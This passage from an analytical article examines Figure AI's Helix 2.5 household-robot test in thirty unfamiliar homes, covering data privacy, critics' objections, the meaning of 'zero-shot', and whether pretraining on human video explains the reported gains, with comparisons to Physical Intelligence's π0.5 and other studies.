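The privacy questions are most serious when a contributor films in someone else's home. A New York service called Shift offers free cleaning in return for footage from cameras on the cleaners' heads. OECD's *Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning in Exchange for AI Training Data* (2026) lists it as a privacy concern, even though the company reportedly anonymizes personal data. Bookings through Index raise a similar concern. Figure's description of its five processing stages doesn't mention blurring faces or removing other personal details.

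Figure's *Privacy Policy* (2026) treats use of the company's services as consent to its collection and use of personal data. ConductAtlas, a website that analyses such policies, reads it as covering photos, videos and recordings of users and their surroundings. It also reads the policy as allowing Figure to keep the data for as long as it has a business purpose, and to pass the data to any new owner of the company. It adds that biometric data laws in states such as Illinois and Texas may give users further rights.

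The policy took effect in January 2026, months before the app appeared, so Index may have additional terms. Treating use as consent also makes more sense for a contributor than for a flatmate, child or restaurant customer who walks into the shot and has never opened the app.

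## The critics' case: unreliable, or not general at all

Within three days of Helix 2.5's launch, two people who build robots had publicly attacked it, according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Such criticism is unusual, since robotics companies usually praise a rival's demonstration politely. Tony Zhao objected that a robot that fails so often can't do useful work, and Nikolai Ensslen argued that it hasn't learned to generalize at all. Both relied on numbers that Figure itself had published. Few academic roboticists appear to have commented on the test, so the sharpest technical criticism comes from people who have their own robots to promote.

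### Zhao: useful work has to be reliable

Zhao is co-founder and chief executive of Sunday Robotics, which is developing a wheeled home robot called Memo. He is also one of the main creators of ALOHA, a system for recording two-armed teleoperation, and of ACT, a method of imitation learning. He therefore has no quarrel with training robots on recorded behaviour. He objects to the 183 failures, and puts his standard as a sum:

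useful work = generalization + reliability

The plus sign understates his point, because he requires both, and more of one can't make up for a lack of the other. 极客公园 explains why this matters in a home, where the robot may handle fragile things and share the floor with children and pets. An owner who can't tell in advance which attempts will fail has to check all of them. Suppose a household asks for all three chores every day, and the robot succeeds at the rates Figure measured. If the results are independent, the chance of finding everything done is

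0.62 × 0.40 × 0.67 ≈ 0.17

or about one day in six.

Zhao's company had made the same case before Figure's launch. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) compares today's robot demonstrations to the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted twelve seconds and came decades before flying was safe. Sunday argues that robotics now also has to measure how well performance holds up as conditions change. It presents its model as the first to achieve this, and reports a success rate above 99% at folding single garments, a smaller job than Figure's four towels. Zhao is thus asking people to judge home robots on the measure where his company looks best, though it may still be the right measure.

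It is less clear how reliable a home robot has to be. Kyle Vogt, who runs another home-robot maker, The Bot Company, thinks 90–99% is enough, according to Sacra's *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba*. He thinks self-driving cars need at least 99.999% because their failures can kill someone, whereas a home robot that fails leaves a toy on the floor. The lower standard suits his company, which may well start with toy pickup.

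Helix 2.5 misses even Vogt's bar if one attempt means one whole chore. But suppose an attempt means a single toy. If the robot's chance of success is the same for every toy, and a missed toy is the only way to fail, then finishing a room of 14 toys 40% of the time implies a success rate per toy of

0.40^(1/14) ≈ 0.94

By this count the robot is already within Vogt's range. Someone who comes home to find 13 of 14 toys in the basket gets most of the benefit, but Zhao counts that trial among the 183 failures. The total therefore overstates how often the robot was useless, although it may include some safety stops.

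Figure does not appear to have answered Zhao's criticism of Helix 2.5. But when he asked, after the launch of Helix 02, why the company showed its robot handling only plastic tableware, Adcock posted a video of it handling glassware. The video showed that the robot could hold a glass, but not how often it would break one. Figure did publish a success rate for Helix 2.5, and Zhao now says that the rate is too low.

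### Ensslen: a general skill works every time

Ensslen co-founded Synapticon, a company that makes motion-control technology for robots, and used to run it. He is now developing humanoids and the AI to control them, so he too is a potential competitor. He praised Figure for publishing its success rates, then argued that those rates are themselves evidence against its method. Step by step, his argument runs:

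1. A system generalizes only if it works in a new place and works there every time.
2. Helix 2.5 failed to finish 44% of its chores in new homes.
3. Helix 2.5 therefore does not generalize.
4. Helix 2.5 learned by imitation.
5. Imitation learning therefore does not generalize.

The second and fourth steps are hard to dispute. The first is a definition, and most of the argument rests on it.

If an experienced driver stalls an unfamiliar rental car at the first junction, most people would say that the driver has a general skill and made a mistake. Under Ensslen's definition, the driver has no general skill, and nor does anyone else, because nobody succeeds every time. The definition also doesn't distinguish Helix 2.5 from the version without pretraining. Neither meets it, although one did six times as well as the other.

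Ensslen could reply that driving a strange car is the wrong comparison. An adult who has learned to fold towels can fold them in any house, on any table, almost without fail. If someone managed a set of four only 62% of the time, with three minutes for each towel, we would doubt that they had learned to fold. "Every time" would then mean the near-perfect consistency that people show at simple chores. That is a fairer standard, and Helix 2.5 falls far short of it.

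Even so, falling short of it may have nothing to do with the homes being new. The robot might be just as clumsy in the places where it learned. A better measure of generalization compares the two:

generalization gap = success rate in familiar places − success rate in new places

Under Ensslen's definition, a robot that scores 60% in familiar places and 56% in new ones gets the same verdict as one that drops from 99% to 56%. The first generalizes well but isn't very good at the chore, while the second has learned the chore but depends heavily on its surroundings, so their engineers would need to fix quite different things.

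In Figure's comparison, Helix 02 did about as well in a familiar place as Helix 2.5 did in new ones, which suggests that Helix 2.5 is closer to the first case. But the two models differ in design and training data, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Testing Helix 2.5 in the places where it learned the chores would measure the gap directly.

Physical Intelligence defines generalization as a matter of degree that has to happen at many levels. By this definition, a robot could handle an unfamiliar duvet but not a bunk bed. The company trains robots on recorded behaviour, so it has its own reasons to prefer this definition.

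Ensslen's last step generalizes from one robot to a whole method of training. One system's 44% failure rate can't establish that every system of its kind must fail, so the argument needs a reason why imitation would hit a limit. One reason, offered by 极客公园, is that a traditional vision-language-action model in a situation its training didn't cover may repeat a familiar movement without working out why it failed. Critics can then say that Helix 2.5 is still only imitating, but from a wider range of examples.

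Some academic roboticists hold a milder version of this view. In slides that predate Helix 2.5, Mahi Shafiullah writes that "our best methods are still (mostly) interpolation", meaning that they handle situations that lie between those in the training data. A robot trained on beds 40 and 60 cm high can probably cope with one of 50 cm. With enough video from enough bedrooms, most beds in the Bay Area may fall between beds in the training data. The limitation would then matter little to users, except in a home that is unlike all the others. Shafiullah also raises the option of building imperfect robots and improving them over successive versions, and notes that this approach worked well for language models.

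In the video from the thirty homes, Helix 2.5 changed its angle after a failed grasp, which is some evidence against the view that the robot gets stuck repeating itself. It may have learned this from people who do the same in Index, in which case the recovery is also a kind of imitation. The dispute is then about what the robot understands, which success rates alone can't settle.

极客公园 thinks Ensslen's verdict would have seemed too harsh a few years ago, and attributes the change partly to OpenAI's GPT-6. GPT-6 may not be especially fast or steady when it controls a robot, but it can attempt a task it wasn't trained for, look at the result and correct itself. Some people in the industry now expect the same of any system said to generalize.

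### Brooks: video leaves out touch

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and spent years building humanoids at MIT. A year before Helix 2.5, he argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that robots can't learn to use their hands well from video alone. He called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. The essay appeared in September 2025, within about a week of Figure's announcement of Project Go-Big. His current company builds wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why it bothers when they expect humanoids to take over most human jobs in two years.

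He starts with the successes that encourage companies like Figure. Speech recognition systems, image labelling systems and language models all learned from enormous amounts of data, but engineers first put that data into a suitable form. They cut sound into short overlapping frames and split it into frequency bands, arranged pixels in a grid, and broke text into fragments of words. They could do this because people had long been able to record sounds, pictures and words and send them to someone else. There is no such technology for touch. A person can film a towel, but can't record how it feels and play the feeling back to someone else.

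Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show how much video leaves out. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and needed four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger, and video records none of what they sense.

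Brooks also doubts that a policy, which goes straight from sensing to movement, is the right thing to learn. People often seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch.

The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one Brooks draws. The woman did light the match, using her eyes and the feeling she had left, so fingertip touch made the job much easier but was not essential. But she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips, which a network trained on video lacks.

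Brooks's description also fits Figure's video dataset better than it fits Figure's robots, which have some sense of touch. Even before it added fingertip sensors, the company fed force measurements into the policy that sorted packages on Figure 02, according to Figure's *Scaling Helix*. In Helix 2.5, any skill that depends on touch presumably had to come from the task data. Brooks's objection then depends on whether a limited set of robot recordings is enough to teach what millions of videos leave out.

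The three chores in the test are a weak test of Brooks's argument. His essay quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding towels takes little force, that a robot can check its grip by eye, and that a precision of one to three centimetres is good enough. Picking up toys and spreading a duvet are probably about as forgiving. Figure's 237 successes are therefore weak evidence against Brooks, whose argument allows for all of them. Holson has proposed harder tests, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand. Success at those, after training mostly on video, would be much stronger evidence against Brooks.

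Brooks does not appear to have commented directly on Helix 2.5, but his later essays make broader points about how technologies develop. In August he wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations. On 8 November, seven weeks after Figure's launch, he compared machine learning in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (2026) to steam power, which transformed the world for about two centuries but was no use for aeroplanes. Current machine learning methods, he writes, "may run out of steam", and nobody knows when. This claim is much more cautious than the one about dexterity, and no result from thirty homes could refute it.

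### Show homes, and the view from the middle

Critics had long said that Figure filmed its robots in well-lit show homes. Li Yuan, a reporter who covered the dispute for 极客公园, felt after watching the new video that Figure had now filmed in thirty such homes. Brooks had made a similar complaint about the Project Go-Big videos, calling the first "distinctly unmessy" and unlike any home that ordinary people live in. If the impression is right, the robot succeeded in many homes of one kind, rentals that were fairly tidy even with a dozen toys thrown around, and might do worse in a dim flat with laundry on the floor and boxes along the wall. But the impression comes from footage that Figure selected, and Li still calls the result impressive progress.

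Most humanoid videos also don't show anyone standing near the robot, according to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, which reports that Brooks wouldn't go within three feet of a humanoid in case it fell. In the living-room run, somebody did get close enough to hand Figure's robot a basket, but that is still far from letting it work among children.

Most press coverage falls between Figure's enthusiasm and its rivals' dismissal. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees progress in adapting robots to new surroundings but judges a 56% success rate too low for everyday chores. She also counts the time owners spend supervising a robot and correcting its failures as part of its cost. Bernard (2026), in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison*, calls the result far from perfect, although his headline,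 that everything went "(almost) well", is generous given the robot's 183 failures.

Gubailovsky (2026) argues in *Роботы-гуманоиды Helix осваивают уборку в незнакомых домах* that reliability is only part of what Helix 2.5 lacks. He measures it against a test attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters a random house, finds the kitchen and the coffee machine, works out how to use the machine and makes coffee. He considers the transfer of skills to unfamiliar homes an important step, but only the first stage of that test, because Figure chose the robot's three chores in advance. Even a perfect score in all thirty homes would not show that the robot could do other chores.

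Figure's official position is close to this, but the company is more optimistic about the remaining failures. It is betting $3.5 billion of computing power and a growing supply of video that larger-scale training will remove many of them.

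## How much was new to the robot

Adcock announced that the robots were working in the thirty homes "without any new training". Figure had already taught them each chore in other places. As 极客公园 explains, the robot did not work out how to make a bed just from hearing an instruction. "Zero-shot" applies to the homes, their layouts and the objects the robot handled.

Figure has used "zero-shot" differently elsewhere. For the first Helix, it meant picking up objects that were absent from the training data. In Project Go-Big, it meant that a robot could navigate after training only on video of people, without robot demonstrations. Helix 2.5 would not meet the Go-Big standard if any of its task data came from teleoperation, which seems likely. A zero-shot success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was new to the robot.

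### From a new position to a new country

| What can be new | Helix 2.5 in the thirty-home test |
|---|---|
| Position of the objects | New in every trial |
| Objects | New toys, towels and bedding, but familiar kinds of object |
| Room | New |
| Home | New: Figure had collected no data in any of the thirty |
| Chore | Not new: Figure had taught all three |
| Kind of building, region or country | Not tested: all thirty were Bay Area homes |

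A new toy position is easier than a new room or a new home for a policy that works from camera images, because the images show where the toy is. A new room changes the light, the floor and the space to walk in, and a new home changes all of these and the furniture.

The objects were new only in a limited sense. According to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, Figure checked them against the task data, but the reported check did not cover Index. Companies sell the same duvets and plastic toys by the million, so identical copies of some test objects probably appear in Index's videos. This is a small concern, because a video of a person holding a toy doesn't show how it behaves in Figure 03's hand. More importantly, although individual items such as towels were unfamiliar, the robot never had to handle a kind of object that its task data lacked.

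The chores were not new to Figure either. Its engineers had taught earlier versions of Helix to fold towels, tidy a living room and make a bed. Helix 2.5 started from random weights, so none of that training carried over directly, but the engineers already knew much about which recordings each chore needs. Each chore also had its own checkpoint, so a person or another program had to load the right one before the robot could start.

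Homes in another country would have tested the robot differently, perhaps with a futon on the floor, a much smaller bedroom or a duvet folded in a way that is uncommon in California. Index has contributors in 108 countries, so the pretraining may have covered some of these differences. It is unknown whether that would be enough without task data from similar homes.

### Did the test homes resemble the training places?

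Figure's headquarters are in San Jose, in the same region as the test homes. If its staff recorded the task data in nearby rentals, the robot may have learned to make beds in rooms with bed frames, carpets and windows similar to those in the test. According to the published accounts, the data came from other places, but they don't give the locations or the number of places.

How much the 56% success rate reveals about the robot's ability to work in unfamiliar homes depends heavily on how many places the task data came from. Success in the thirty test homes would be more impressive if that data came from five rooms in an office than if it came from two hundred Bay Area rentals.

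One result suggests that the test homes did not closely resemble the places where Figure recorded the task data. The version without pretraining learned from the same data but succeeded in only about 9% of trials, and it would probably have done better if the homes had been near copies of those places. But it may have learned the chores badly, and then it would have failed in the original places too. Trials there would show which explanation is right, but the reported results include none.

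### What the 1.90% rules out

The test chores may not have been entirely new to the robot either. Figure pays people to film chores such as folding laundry, so its pretraining dataset, Index, contains versions of what the robot later did in the test. Figure responds that no single test chore made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data.

At most 5.7% of Index shows people doing any of the three chores. This rules out the simplest suspicion, that Figure built Index mainly around the test.

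But 1.90% of so large a dataset is still a lot of practice, and it is not a small share for a single task. Figure counts 373 different tasks in every 1,000 hours of Index, so the average task takes up

1 ÷ 373 ≈ 0.27%

of such a sample. A chore at the 1.90% limit would be about seven times as common as that.

The share also depends on how broadly Figure defines a chore. Folding a shirt, a pillowcase or a tablecloth involves many of the same movements as folding a towel, but a label limited to towels would leave all three out of the count. The accounts of the test don't explain which labels Figure included.

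The 1.90% is a share of chores and doesn't directly measure how often rooms appear in the videos. A contributor who vacuums a living room also films the sofa, the rug and perhaps the toys under the table, and one who packs a suitcase films a bed. A network can learn a lot about bedrooms from videos in which nobody makes a bed, which is largely the point of pretraining on varied data. A home can therefore be new to the robot even if everything in it resembles things in those videos.

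Figure already converts video into embeddings to find near-duplicates, so it could measure how new the thirty homes were to the robot by comparing images of them with Index, and report how close the nearest matches are. If the robot did just as well in the homes least like anything in Index, the case for generalization would be much stronger.

### π0.5 and other tests in unseen homes

At least one model did chores in unfamiliar homes before Helix 2.5. In April 2025, seventeen months before Figure's launch, Physical Intelligence reported a test of π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controlled wheeled robots with arms. The robots had to put away dishes, make beds and clear bedroom floors in homes absent from the training data.

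π0.5 learned from a deliberate mixture of sources. About 400 hours came from the same mobile robots that the company used in its experiments. The rest included recordings from other kinds of robot, some of them stationary arms in many other homes, as well as images and text from the web and sessions in which a person talked a robot through a chore. At each stage the model first outputs the next step in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then computes one second of movement as 50 small commands. A single model handles all the chores, so a user can switch from dishes to bedding with a sentence. In this respect, π0.5 was more general than Helix 2.5's three checkpoints.

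The evaluation was small, with only three unseen homes according to *Section 6 · what the recipe buys*, a technical commentary on the model. The commentary calls the result real, since earlier models of this type achieved almost nothing in an unfamiliar kitchen, but says it doesn't amount to generalization to arbitrary settings.

Physical Intelligence also scored its robots more leniently. It averaged success over the parts of a chore, for example the percentage of objects that ended up in the right place. A robot that put away eight of ten dishes in every run would score 80% under this method and zero under Figure's, which gives no partial credit. So the two companies' success rates can't be compared directly.

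In one of Physical Intelligence's experiments, the robot had to move a named object into a drawer. Some of the objects belonged to categories that its training data did not cover, a kind of novelty that Figure's trials did not test. π0.5 succeeded 94% of the time. Without the web data, the rate fell to 74%, mostly because the model was worse at recognising what it had been asked for. Leaving out the recordings from stationary robots in many other homes had a larger effect, lowering the rate to 31%.

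To measure how much difference an unfamiliar home makes, Physical Intelligence also trained versions of the model on data from different numbers of places and tested each one in places it had not seen. For comparison, it trained another version with data from the test places. Performance rose steadily as the company added training environments. After about 100, the model did almost as well as the version trained on the test places, so by then the unfamiliar surroundings were hurting its performance very little. The remaining failures must have come mostly from other weaknesses, which recording data in each home would not have fixed.

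Figure has published nothing as direct, because its comparison with Helix 02 changed both the model and the place. Physical Intelligence's result also shows why it matters how many places Figure trained in, a number Figure has not given. If Figure recorded task data in a hundred homes, good performance in a new one would be roughly what π0.5 had led people to expect.

Some newer work changes the robot as well as its surroundings. *RDT2*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of household demonstrations, which people recorded in many places with a hand-held device. The model is meant to follow instructions on different robot arms without new training for each. Figure ran every trial on Figure 03, and fine-tuning had already fitted the policies to that robot's joints and sensors, so the trials did not test transfer to a new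 robot.

### What Figure was first to do

Figure says Helix 2.5 is the first demonstration on this scale of a humanoid generalizing zero-shot with its whole body. That claim is narrower than it may sound, because each qualifier excludes some earlier work.

The terms "humanoid" and "whole body" exclude π0.5, Physical Intelligence's model for wheeled robots. Figure's version of the problem is harder because its policy has to control everything from the legs to the fingers at once, whereas a wheeled robot doesn't have to keep its balance while it leans over a bed. The difference matters little to the resident unless the home has stairs or gaps too narrow for wheels. Figure can't claim to have the first robot to tidy or make beds in strangers' homes, because Physical Intelligence had already tried both.

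"On this scale" is the more useful part of the claim. Thirty homes give a much better idea of how a robot will do in the next one than three homes can, however many trials a company runs in each. Suppose a robot's true success rate varies between homes with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, the value that follows from a within-home correlation of 0.1. That variation alone then gives the average a standard error of

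16 ÷ √3 ≈ 9.2 points with three homes

16 ÷ √30 ≈ 2.9 points with thirty homes

With three homes, one awkward bedroom can change the whole result.

The claim is plausible within these limits, and none of the earlier tests described above contradicts it. But Modern Robotics & A.I. points out that nobody has independently tested any of Figure's home demonstrations.

### The apple and the moved table

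Two months after the launch, Figure became involved in a public argument about a much simpler kind of novelty, whether robot demonstrations were unscripted at all. According to 中国蓝新闻's *马斯克称演示机器人是预编排不是真AI* (2026), Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid called Optimus, said in October that people had choreographed almost all the complex robot demonstrations then on show and were operating the robots by remote control. He said real AI has to cope with situations it hasn't seen.

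On 18 November, at the TomorrowX summit, Musk gave the example of a robot that picks up an apple from a table but may no longer be able to find it if someone then moves the table. Müller calls this a simple example in *Figure AI*. It is, at least for a robot that looks where it is reaching, but one that replays stored movements would grasp at the place where the apple used to be.

Adcock replied on 23 November with a 41-second video. In it, according to 快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026), Figure 03 picks up an apple on request and puts it back. A staff member then moves the table and asks for the apple again, and the robot walks to the table's new position and picks it up. Adcock called the performance "zero shot and fully autonomous". Corey Lynch, who directs Figure's AI work, said the company had collected no task data specific to the scene.

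Lynch's statement is about the place and doesn't establish whether the robot had practised picking up apples, or similar objects, elsewhere. The visible change in the video is at the bottom of the scale from a new position to a new country, since the apple and the table are the same and the position differs by only a short distance. All 420 trials of Helix 2.5 had already involved new positions, in unfamiliar homes.

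The video is a reasonable answer to the example Musk gave in November, because a robot replaying fixed movements could not have found the apple unless staff had arranged in advance exactly where the table would go. It is a weaker answer to the charge of remote control. An operator with a headset could produce the same 41 seconds of footage, so viewers have to take Figure's word that nobody was controlling the robot.

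They also can't tell how many attempts came before the one Adcock posted. Even a robot that succeeds only one time in five will very probably produce a good video if its makers film it ten times:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The Decoder raised the same problem with the Helix 02 dishwasher video, for which Figure gave neither an error rate nor the number of attempts. The thirty-home test is more informative because Figure counted the failures. The apple attempt should not be counted as a 421st trial, because Figure chose which attempt to publish, though including it would barely change the success rate.

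The apple video does add a disturbance in the middle of a job. The reported rules for the thirty homes include people making a mess before each trial, but nothing about moving furniture once the robot has started. In a real household, children may take toys back out of the basket, or someone may sit down on the half-made bed. Physical Intelligence had shown people interfering with its robots in the π0.5 videos of 2025, so such disturbances weren't new to the field either. To learn how well Figure 03 copes with them, somebody outside the company would have to choose the room, the object and the moment to move the table, and count the attempts. The same applies to Optimus, whose real abilities Musk promised in November to show within a month or two.

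## Whether video of people produced the gain

The homes and objects in Figure's test were new to the robot, so its ability to handle them came from its training. Figure credits the video of people in Index, but the ability could also have come from the task data. According to 智东西, Figure ran a comparison to find out which one produced it.

### The comparison with and without Index

For each chore, Figure trained one policy that started from random weights and learned only from the task data. It trained another that started from the weights produced by pretraining on Index, then gave it the same task data. The two had the same architecture. Figure also used the same hyperparameters for both, which are settings such as how far each training step changes the weights. Both policies controlled the same type of robot under the same rules. *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* gives the counts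 from Figure's chart:

| Chore | Without Index | With Index | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54 |
| Tidying the living room | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 35 |
| Making the bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 56 |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | 48 |

The text of Figure's announcement gives 9% as the total success rate without Index, and most press reports repeat that number. The chart and Fox give 8%, and 35 successes in 420 trials is 8.3%. The error makes the improvement look slightly smaller than it was. 爱范儿 reports a 522% improvement, which is the increase from 9% to 56%, but the counts give 577%.

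A gap of 48 points is too large to be due to chance. Even if every trial in a home had ended the same way, so that each policy's 140 trials per chore counted as only 30 independent trials in all, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 28 to 68 points.

The policy without Index may have been less helpless than its score suggests, however. Under whole-task scoring, a moderate error rate on each object was enough to ruin nearly every attempt. The calculation that put Helix 2.5 at about 94% per toy also works for towels and for the policy without Index:

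| | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Per toy, in a room of 14 | 0.05^(1/14) ≈ 81% | 0.40^(1/14) ≈ 94% |
| Per towel, in a set of 4 | 0.086^(1/4) ≈ 54% | 0.62^(1/4) ≈ 89% |

These figures are rough, and the true averages would be lower if some homes were much harder than others. Pretraining multiplied the number of tidied living rooms by eight, but it could have done so just by cutting the failure rate per toy from about 19% to 6%. Index may therefore have made an existing skill about three times as reliable, and other kinds of pretraining might do the same.

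### What a start from random weights leaves open

The two policies differed only in their starting weights. 腾讯科技 reports that Figure therefore regards the gap as a direct measure of what Index pretraining contributed. That is correct if the alternative is no pretraining. The comparison also answers Figure's original question, because the task data alone wasn't enough.

But few robotics companies would choose to start from scratch. The first Helix and Helix 02 both started from a vision-language model, which could already recognize a towel. The policy without Index had to learn to tell a towel from the table under it, and a shadow from a toy, using only the recordings that trained it to fold and pick up. Such a policy will probably do badly in a new home even if people's movements are not especially useful for training a robot.

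Videos of people contain several kinds of information that could have helped. They show what household objects look like from head height, in many rooms and kinds of light. They also show the order in which people do things, such as straightening the pillows before spreading the duvet, and how hands move. Only the hand movements are hard to find in the pictures and text that companies use to train vision-language models. Robotics researchers have also used human video for years just to teach networks to see. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes early projects of that kind, which improved robot policies without teaching them any actions.

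The 48-point gap is also hard to judge without knowing the amount of task data, which Figure did not disclose. If there were only ten hours of recordings per chore, a large network starting from random weights would have been very unlikely to succeed, and almost any sensible pretraining would have improved the results dramatically. The same gap would be much more impressive if there were thousands of hours.

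The identical hyperparameters are a smaller problem. A network that starts from random weights often needs a longer training run than a pretrained one, so settings that suit the pretrained policy may put the other at a disadvantage. Keeping the settings equal is standard practice, but a stricter comparison would also have included runs with settings tuned separately for each policy.

To credit human video in particular, Figure would have to compare Helix 2.5 with policies that had other advantages:

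| Starting point | Training for the chore | What it would mean if the policy matched Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A vision-language model | The same task data | Knowing what things look like and are called is enough, and people's movements add little |
| A model pretrained on robot recordings of many other chores | The same task data | Broad experience matters, but it needn't come from people |
| Random weights | Much more task data | Index replaces task data and provides nothing that more recordings could not |

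The vision-language model is the most important of these, because engineers can download one for free. Figure has built two generations of Helix on such a model, so it could presumably run the test.

A comparison between video of people and robot data could use equal hours or equal spending. An hour of robot recordings may well teach a robot more than an hour of video, since it contains the robot's own commands, but video may still be the better purchase because it is much cheaper. Other sources fall between the two, such as the hand-held recording device used for *RDT2*.

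More task data is a more realistic alternative than it sounds. At the $30 an hour that Figure offers people to wear sensor equipment, the $15 million it had paid Index's contributors by late August would cover the wages for

$15,000,000 ÷ $30 = 500,000 hours

That is a thousand times the teleoperation data used for the first Helix, although the estimate leaves out the cost of robots and equipment. Figure would also have to divide those hours among all the chores it ever wants to teach, whereas it can use Index for every one of them.

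Physical Intelligence came closer to such a comparison with π0.5, when it removed one source of training data at a time, whereas Figure changed all of the network's pretraining at once.

### Half the task data of Helix 02

Figure's other comparison comes closer to the missing test because the Helix 02 policy in it did start from a vision-language model. Helix 2.5 roughly matched that policy's success rate with half the task data.

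The press accounts describe a single chore but don't name it, which makes the match hard to interpret. Both models succeeded about 40% of the time if the chore was tidying the living room, or about 67% if it was making the bed. Either way, assuming Figure scored both models by the same strict rule, Helix 2.5 only matched a model that was far from dependable even in a place it had trained in.

A lot changed between the two models besides the pretraining:

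| | Helix 02 | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | A vision-language model | Random, then pretrained on Index |
| Where the task data came from | The place of the test | Other places |
| Amount of task data | Twice as much | Half as much |
| Places tested | One | Thirty |

Figure launched the two models almost eight months apart, so its engineers may also have improved the architecture, the training method or the quality of the recordings. Any of these could reduce the amount of data the model needs to learn a chore. Outsiders can't tell from the published accounts how much of Helix 02's three-network design carried over to Helix 2.5.

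Not all of these differences favour the newer model. Helix 02 had recordings of the room it worked in, while Helix 2.5 had no such recordings. It is hard to see how Helix 2.5 could have overcome that disadvantage with less data unless its pretraining or some other change was a considerable improvement. The comparison is therefore the better of Figure's two pieces of evidence that Index offers more than a vision-language model does, even though it is less well controlled than the other experiment.

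Halving the data may be less impressive than it sounds, because extra recordings usually help less as they accumulate. Helix 02 might have done almost as well with half of its own data, in which case Helix 2.5's reduction would be nothing special. Figure could test this by training Helix 02 again on half of the on-site recordings. If its success rate dropped sharply, the reduction would be real.

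### Fourteen hours of video at Physical Intelligence

Other groups have tested more directly how much human video contributes. The experiment that seems to conflict most with Figure's came from Physical Intelligence in December 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on equal parts robot data and human video. They used only 14 hours of video, in which people wore a camera on the head and sometimes one on each wrist, kept their hands in view, and repeated the same four tasks.

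Each task contained something that appeared only in the video. The robot recordings for one task, for example, showed robots putting eggs into cartons but never sorting them. The researchers then compared the model with a version fine-tuned on robot data alone:

| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home used in the test | 32% | 71% |
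| Tidying the top of a dresser | The home used in the test | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The spice rack and dresser scores are success rates. The other two scores measure how many objects or eggs ended up in the right place. Without the video, the robot put eggs into the cartons more or less at random.

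So the robot did learn something from the video of people, and the egg task shows that it learned more than what a kitchen looks like. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a plain vision-language model that had no robot pretraining, and with models pretrained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety in their robot data. But adding human video didn't help the plain model or the one pretrained on 25%. On the dresser task it didn't help even at 50%, and may have done some harm. Clear gains appeared only at 75% and above, and data from other types of robot increased them further.

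This looks like bad news for Figure. Helix 2.5 had no robot pretraining, which puts it at the end of the scale where human video did not help Physical Intelligence.

The researchers also compared human video with recordings from the robot itself. On the egg and dresser tasks, similar amounts of each produced similar results. On the table-clearing task, human data alone scored 25% and robot data 65%. About seven and a half hours of recordings from a different robot arm also helped on that task, but less than recordings from the robot itself. Physical Intelligence concludes that, for training purposes, a person is much like another kind of robot. By that reasoning, human video should help Figure but not replace recordings from Figure 03.

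### More human video, the same robot data

In *EgoStudy*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of human video with controls that Figure's comparison lacks. They kept the robot data fixed at about 354 hours, some from a real two-armed robot with five-fingered hands and the rest from simulated kitchens. They trained models with 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of human video. Every model received the same number of robot examples and training steps, so any improvement had to come from the larger pool of video.

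They did this for two kinds of policy, both built on networks already trained on visual data. One was a vision-language-action model, which started from an openly available vision-language model. The other was a world-action model, which started from a network that generates video and predicts both how the scene will look and how the robot should move.

More human video did reduce the error in predicted wrist position, by about 20% for the vision-language-action model and 19% for the world-action model, on recordings from the real robot that the models had not trained on. It also raised success in the simulated kitchens, measured after further training on the simulated robot's own data, from 38.3% to 43.8% for the vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model.

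With 240 trials for each model, gains of five or six points could be due to chance. The main evidence for a real improvement is that both kinds of policy improved by about the same amount and made smaller errors. Still, a hundredfold increase in human video improved these policies by five or six points, while Index improved Figure's by 48.

The gain was also uneven. The models got better at predicting where the wrist should go, but did not consistently improve at predicting how it should turn or what the fingers should do. Yuan and colleagues suspect that human and robot hands differ too much, and that software estimates finger positions from video too inaccurately. Physical Intelligence's software also couldn't reliably estimate how far open a person's hand was, so the company trained its model to open and close the gripper using only robot data.

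This fits Figure's three chores rather well. To put a toy in a basket or pull a duvet up a bed, a robot mostly has to get its hand to the right place, and a slightly misplaced finger usually does no harm. If Index helped in the same way, it could contribute much less to jobs such as buttoning a shirt, and Figure would have measured the benefit of human video on chores that suit it.

Variety in the video also seems to matter. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a mixture of sources with a similar amount of video from a single dataset, wrist-position errors were 2.8 to 5.7 times as large, though they caution that a difference in robot supervision explains part of the increase. Index should be varied, because its contributors live in so many countries.

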